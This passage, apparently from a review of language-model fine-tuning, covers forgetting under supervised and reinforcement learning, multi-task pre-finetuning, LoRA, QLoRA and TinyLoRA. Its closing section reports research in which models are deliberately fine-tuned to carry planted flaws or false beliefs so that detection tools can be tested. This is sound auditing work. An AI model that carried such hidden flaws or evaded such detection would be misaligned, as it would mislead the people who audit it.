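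Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar view from experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Using answers generated just once by the initial model did not reduce forgetting enough. Lowering the learning rate for SFT also reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short on the new task.

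More careful tuning has since weakened the contrast between SFT and RL. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use with SFT. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points (one example in a test set of 97) and preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. In the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT, Joshi and colleagues found settings that matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting. This makes it doubtful that SFT has to cause forgetting, although Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings and still found a gap in their smaller model. Without such tuning, forgetting can be severe. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities.

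However, a drop in scores doesn't necessarily mean that the representations have collapsed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half. Their representations still encoded the missing rules as equivalent to the remaining ones, and this equivalence began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

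The time until the outputs change is proportional to 1/(learning rate), while the time until the representations decay is proportional to 1/(learning rate)². Halving the learning rate doubles the time needed to learn the new behaviour but quadruples the time before the representations decay. This may be part of why gentler settings worked for Joshi and colleagues, though nobody has shown that the same law holds in models of that size. Collapse in the original sense is probably real but slow, and much of the knowledge that seems lost after a short fine-tuning run may still be in the model.

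### Pre-finetuning on 46 datasets

In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan and colleagues tried to improve the representations before the final fine-tuning by training pretrained RoBERTa and BART models on 46 labelled datasets at once, a stage they called pre-finetuning. Of these datasets, 26 were for classification, ten for common-sense reasoning, six for reading comprehension and four for summarisation. Together they contained 4.8 million examples.

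Training on many tasks at once had often given disappointing results, partly because some tasks dominate others. Aghajanyan and colleagues mixed the tasks within every batch. Each of 64 processors drew examples from one randomly chosen dataset, and the program averaged the processors' gradients before updating the parameters. In a comparison on 35 datasets, this worked better than drawing each batch from a single dataset or going through the datasets one after another.

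They also rescaled the losses. A model that spreads its probability evenly over n possible outputs has a loss of ln n, so they divided each loss by ln n:

- For a yes-or-no task, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and 0.693 / 0.693 = 1.
- For choosing the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln 50,000 ≈ 10.82, and 10.82 / 10.82 = 1.

Without the rescaling, the word-prediction loss would start out nearly 16 times as large as the yes-or-no loss. The rescaling balances the two exactly only when the model gives every option equal probability. If a model gives the right next word a probability of 0.3, its scaled loss is 1.20 / 10.82 ≈ 0.11, while a probability of 0.8 for the right yes-or-no label gives 0.22 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32. Aghajanyan and colleagues chose this rule because it worked best in early trials. BART, unlike RoBERTa, also needed R3F for pre-finetuning to work.

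| Model and task | Without pre-finetuning | With it | Task in the training mix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base, RTE | 78.7 | 87.8 | Yes |
| RoBERTa-Base, QQP | 91.9 | 91.9 | Yes |
| RoBERTa-Large, HellaSwag | 83.4 | 86.4 | Yes |
| BART, HellaSwag | 84.1 | 75.9 | Yes |
| BART, CommonsenseQA | 78.1 | 74.8 | Yes |
| RoBERTa, ANLI | 53.7 | 56.9 | No |
| RoBERTa-Base, sentence parsing | 95.1 | 94.5 | No |

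The largest gain was on RTE, a small dataset, and the mix contained much larger datasets for the same kind of inference. QQP, which has many examples, gained nothing. BART lost 8.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, even though HellaSwag was in the mix. This loss contradicts the paper's statement that every set of tasks improved.

Most of the headline results are for tasks in the pre-finetuning mix, so they show that training on related datasets helps with a task the model has already been trained on. The results on other tasks are better evidence of whether pre-finetuning helps with new ones. The ANLI score rose by 3.2 points, but the score on its hardest round did not improve (44.4 before, 44.2 after), and the mix included two other large inference datasets.

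R3F may account for the whole gain in summarisation. BART with pre-finetuning scored 30.30 on Reddit TIFU, 40.40 on Gigaword (headlines) and 44.45 on CNN/DailyMail, while the earlier paper had reported 30.31, 40.45 and 44.38 with R3F alone.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also varied the number of datasets used to pre-finetune RoBERTa-Base. With fewer than about 15, pre-finetuning mostly made later results worse than plain RoBERTa's. Past a threshold of roughly 10 to 25 datasets, depending on the task, it helped, and more datasets helped more. RTE was an exception and improved from the start. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of datasets from the effect of the particular ones added later.

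### Whether more tasks help

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) dealt with that problem by drawing three random selections for each number of tasks. Working at Google, they collected 107 tasks and used T5, a model that treats every task as turning one text into another. Going from 30 to 55 to 80 tasks generally improved later results when batches were large, and less clearly when they were small. All these sets were above *Muppet*'s critical point. When they fine-tuned on only two families of tasks together, six datasets in all, 21 of 56 combinations did worse than training within one family on the same amount of data, so it does seem common for small mixtures to hurt results.

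They also questioned whether the tasks need a separate training stage. The 107 tasks included those in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The base-sized T5 scored 76.1 on SuperGLUE. Pre-finetuning on the 107 tasks raised this to 78.1, and mixing them into pretraining from the start raised it to 79.9 with less computation. The advantage of mixing shrank as models got larger, from 3.8 points for the smallest to 0.4 for the largest.

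Instruction tuning describes each task in words, so the extra tasks could now prepare a model to attempt new ones without a new head or further training. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a Meta project whose authors included Zettlemoyer, trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 tasks. Performance on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks, even for tasks from categories absent from training. Performance on tasks that were in every training set stayed the same. This is better evidence than *Muppet*'s that variety prepares a model for new tasks, and it suggests that variety does little for a task the model is already training on. Adding more categories improved results when the prompt contained no worked examples, but tended to lower them when it contained five.

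In 2025 and 2026, researchers who study fine-tuning usually start from a model that has already been through such a stage. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which the developers had trained to follow instructions. RL may come after SFT. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL restores abilities the model lost late in SFT on unfamiliar kinds of problems, but rarely beats the best performance reached during SFT.

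Mixing tasks has also become a way to protect what a model already knows. Iyer and colleagues added 5% pretraining text to their instruction data because it improved results on unseen tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains instruction-tuned models on a series of tasks while replaying some earlier ones, using answers the model itself produced. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average drop in score on earlier tasks shrank from 13.9 points to 0.65 with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.3 with a budget of 1%.

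## From intrinsic dimension to LoRA and smaller adapters

The finding that fine-tuning needs few trained values soon contributed to a practical method called low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *LoRA*, which came out that June, six months after the intrinsic dimension paper. They wanted a way to adapt GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with fewer resources. Each fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes.

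### What LoRA took and what it added

Hu and colleagues cite the finding in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that a pretrained model can still learn a task when a random projection confines training to a small subspace. "Inspired by this", they propose their own hypothesis that the change to each weight matrix during fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank".

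The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and a rank-1 matrix is the product of one column and one row. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix W and learns the change to it as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, then at rank 1, B is a column of 1,000 numbers and A is a row of 1,000. That makes 2,000 trained values, compared with a million in full fine-tuning. At rank 8, there would be 16,000. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model, as it does in subspace training. After training, one can add BA to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

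LoRA shrank the file for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes when it used rank 4 in two of the attention matrices of each layer. (Attention is the part of the network that combines information from different words.) It also cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

LoRA scored about as well as full fine-tuning on GPT-3. On WikiSQL, where the model writes a database query to answer a question, full fine-tuning reached 73.8% and LoRA, with 4.7 million trained values, reached 73.4%. On MNLI, an inference task, LoRA was ahead, 91.7% to 89.5%. Rank 1 did almost as well on WikiSQL as rank 64 (73.4% and 73.5%), though when Hu and colleagues adapted only one type of matrix, rank 1 was about 1.7 points worse than rank 4. They didn't expect a small rank to work for every task. In a footnote, they said they thought retraining the whole model could certainly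 do better if the task were in a language the model had not seen in pretraining.

### Low dimension is not low rank

Later work often infers low rank from low intrinsic dimension. *GeLoRA* (Ed-dib, Datbayev and Aboussalah, 2024), for example, describes LoRA and its variants as assuming a low intrinsic dimension, "suggesting that weight updates should similarly exhibit low rank". But the two properties are different, as even a very small matrix can show.

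Suppose the change to a 2 × 2 matrix is z times a fixed matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Only z is trained, so the dimension is 1. But neither row is a multiple of the other, so the change has rank 2, the highest possible, unless z is zero. Similarly, multiplying one nonzero trained value by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent random numbers gives a change of rank 1,000, with probability 1. The updates behind the d90 figures therefore almost certainly had full rank, or close to it.

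Even a rank-1 change to a single matrix of that size takes 2,000 values, about ten times the 207 that RoBERTa-Large needed in total to reach the 90% mark on MRPC. Large models have hundreds of matrices. Rank-1 LoRA on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, trains about 3 million values.

So a task could have a tiny intrinsic dimension and still have no good low-rank solution. The earlier result makes LoRA plausible, because if a few hundred values work in random directions, a few million in directions that training can choose will probably work too. But it doesn't imply that LoRA works, and the evidence for that comes from LoRA's own experiments.

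### QLoRA

With LoRA, the frozen model must still fit in memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 65 billion parameters takes 130 gigabytes, more than a single GPU of the time could hold. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni, Holtzman and Zettlemoyer (2023) stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each, or about 33 gigabytes in total, and trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on top. The gradients pass through the compressed model but change only the adapter. This let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte GPU without losing performance compared with 16-bit fine-tuning. They trained more than 1,000 models this way, including some too large for them to fine-tune in full.

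### Where LoRA and full fine-tuning differ

Most of the tasks in the original LoRA tests were easy for later models. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming and maths instead. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, full fine-tuning on about 100,000 instructions and answers reached 49.7%. LoRA reached 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. When they continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens (word pieces) of code, LoRA reached only 22.4% even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. But LoRA usually preserved more of the model's other abilities.

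They also measured the rank of the weight change, which Hu and colleagues had only hypothesised to be low. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and counted how many directions were needed to account for 90% of the variation in the difference. After 250 million tokens of code, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it kept growing with more data. The low-rank hypothesis therefore does not describe what full fine-tuning does in this setting.

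Good low-rank solutions may still exist, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge. They measured rank only for continued pretraining on code, where LoRA did badly. They also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of directions, so much of the measured rank may not help with the task.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA can reach the same accuracy while changing a model's weights in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods by splitting each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. Full fine-tuning left the largest pieces pointing almost the same way as before. LoRA added new large pieces, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled nothing in the pretrained matrix. These appeared in RoBERTa-Base even when both methods had the same accuracy. In Llama-2-7B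 they appeared at ranks up to 256, but not in a maths model trained at rank 2,048.

In one Llama model trained on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the largest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting, measured by how well the model predicted general text, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking ordinary pieces of similar size made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the intruders themselves cause forgetting. LoRA generally caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after one task, but more after six tasks in a row, with a new adapter merged into the weights each time.

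Raising the rank does not reliably close the gap either. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised LoRA's rank on RoBERTa up to the full width of the layers, but the learned change stayed concentrated in a few directions. They suspect the optimisation is responsible, since at full width LoRA could in theory represent any change.

### When an adapter runs out of room

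In September 2025, John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, which partly reconciles these results. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, looking for the best learning rate in every condition. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at the same rate. Lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their explanation is that an adapter has a limited capacity for information, and learning slows once the data contain more than it can absorb.

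But the adapter has to cover all the layers, especially the large feed-forward ones, which Hu and colleagues had left frozen. Attention-only LoRA with 250 million trained values did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA with 240 million. Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, whatever the rank, and LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher.

For reinforcement learning (RL), even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from a count of bits. In the type of RL used here, the only news in each attempt is its score, which for a right-or-wrong answer is at most one bit. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each gives

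10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits,

while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. In SFT, every token of the example answer carries information, roughly one bit each.

The same kind of count can be applied to the Llama-2-7B results, though neither group did so. The company cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on that model has about 640 million trained values, so it could hold about 1.3 billion bits, far less than the information in 20 billion tokens of code, which fits the shortfall in continued pretraining. But a rank-16 adapter could hold about 80 million bits, and the programming instructions came to only 73 million tokens, so rank 16 should have been roughly enough, yet it was well behind. Capacity seems to be a real limit but not the only one, and the company lists predicting how much capacity a dataset requires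 as an open problem.

### TinyLoRA and 13 trained values

If 3 million values are far more than RL needs, a much smaller adapter might be enough. Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, so Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built a smaller adapter, TinyLoRA, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It works in three steps.

1. Split the frozen matrix W into rank-1 pieces and keep the r largest, written UΣVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small r × r matrix R between them, so that W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.
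2. Replace R by a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ, and train only the u weights.
3. Let many weight matrices share the same weights. If all of them share, the whole model can have a single trained value.

The main experiments use r = 2 because larger values of r made results worse. TinyLoRA makes a low-rank change to each matrix, as LoRA does, and uses a fixed random projection to spread a handful of values over the model, as in the work on intrinsic dimension. Unlike in that work, the directions come from the pretrained weights.

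Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained values (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. With SFT, accuracy reached 83% with 13 values and 84% with 120. They argue that SFT makes the model absorb every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, whereas the reward in RL depends only on what matters. However, the SFT runs used ready-made answers and the RL runs used the model's own, and experiments on forgetting have shown that this difference can matter more than the algorithm. SFT on the model's own correct answers would be a fairer comparison.

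The size of the gain is also uncertain. The paper's results table takes its figures for untrained models from another group, which reported 88.2% on GSM8K for the same model. From that starting point, training 13 values adds less than four points. The two evaluations must have differed, perhaps in the prompt or the required answer format, and part of the 15-point gain may come from learning the format.

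Harder tests are more informative. Morris and colleagues also trained on the most difficult problems from a larger maths collection and averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 values | 196 or 252 values | 392 or 504 values | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |

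(The smaller number of values in each heading belongs to the 7B model.)

For the 7B model, training 13 values gives 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gives 87%. Measuring the share of the gain is much stricter than d90, since the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and would already pass the d90 mark. Still, nearly two thirds of the average gain with 13 values comes from two small sets of contest problems, 30 from AIME and 40 from AMC.

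The table also shows that the larger model needs a smaller update. The 3B model needs 504 values to get the same share of the gain that the 7B model gets with 196. On GSM8K, the trend held across the Qwen2.5 family. Testing one design at several sizes is close to the experiment that Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to do but lacked the resources to run, and the result supports their claim for this kind of task. Morris and colleagues suggest, by extrapolation, that a handful of values may be enough for models with trillions of parameters.

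Such small adapters also make the counting bound on generalisation useful. With 13 values of 16 bits each and GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, the limit on extra error is √(13 × 11.09 / 15,000) ≈ 0.10, compared with 0.56 for MRPC. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds its bounds on TinyLoRA for this reason. The calculation assumes that the pretrained weights do not depend on the training problems, which is doubtful for Qwen.

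Morris and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines Lab had used Llama for its main RL tests because Qwen's pretraining data were known to improve its maths. Llama 3 needed about ten times as many trained values as Qwen for the same performance. It reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 values and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tasks were maths, so nobody yet knows whether training 13 values would help much with other tasks, such as creative writing.

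### A new skill or one already there

Twenty-six bytes hold 208 bits, too few to contain a method for solving word problems. In the GSM8K run, the reward alone could have supplied up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes), so training stored very little of that information. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and only the style had to change, for instance to produce longer answers.

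*LIMA* (2023), which Zettlemoyer co-wrote, had proposed a similar view of the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Its "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, later training should need few examples, and the project collected just 1,000.

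*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that success with few examples shows only that superficial methods work to a certain degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that supporters of the hypothesis have variously counted training examples, parameters changed, and prompts, and that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. It proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task. This is close to reading intrinsic dimension as a description length.

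*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports further evidence of this for maths. For all four pairs of models tested, a rank-32 adapter trained on only 100 problems to imitate an RL-trained model matched that model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks. Similarly, Hu and colleagues had found that in the GPT-3 layer they examined, LoRA mostly strengthened directions that were present but weak in the pretrained weights, by a factor of about 20.

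RL with a tiny adapter, then, almost certainly brings out maths abilities that models like Qwen already have. Calling this a change of "style" may understate it, since training 13 values raised the 7B model's AIME score from 3.3% to 16.0%, and users could not readily draw on that ability before. The conclusion doesn't extend to all fine-tuning. In continued pretraining on code, training more values kept helping, as one would expect if the model was learning new things.

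### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Alignment researchers often fine-tune a model on narrow data to give it a known flaw or false belief, then test whether their tools can find it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activations of 33 such models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations as it writes makes its output resemble its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, so a tool that succeeds on such test models may do worse on a flaw that arises in broader training.
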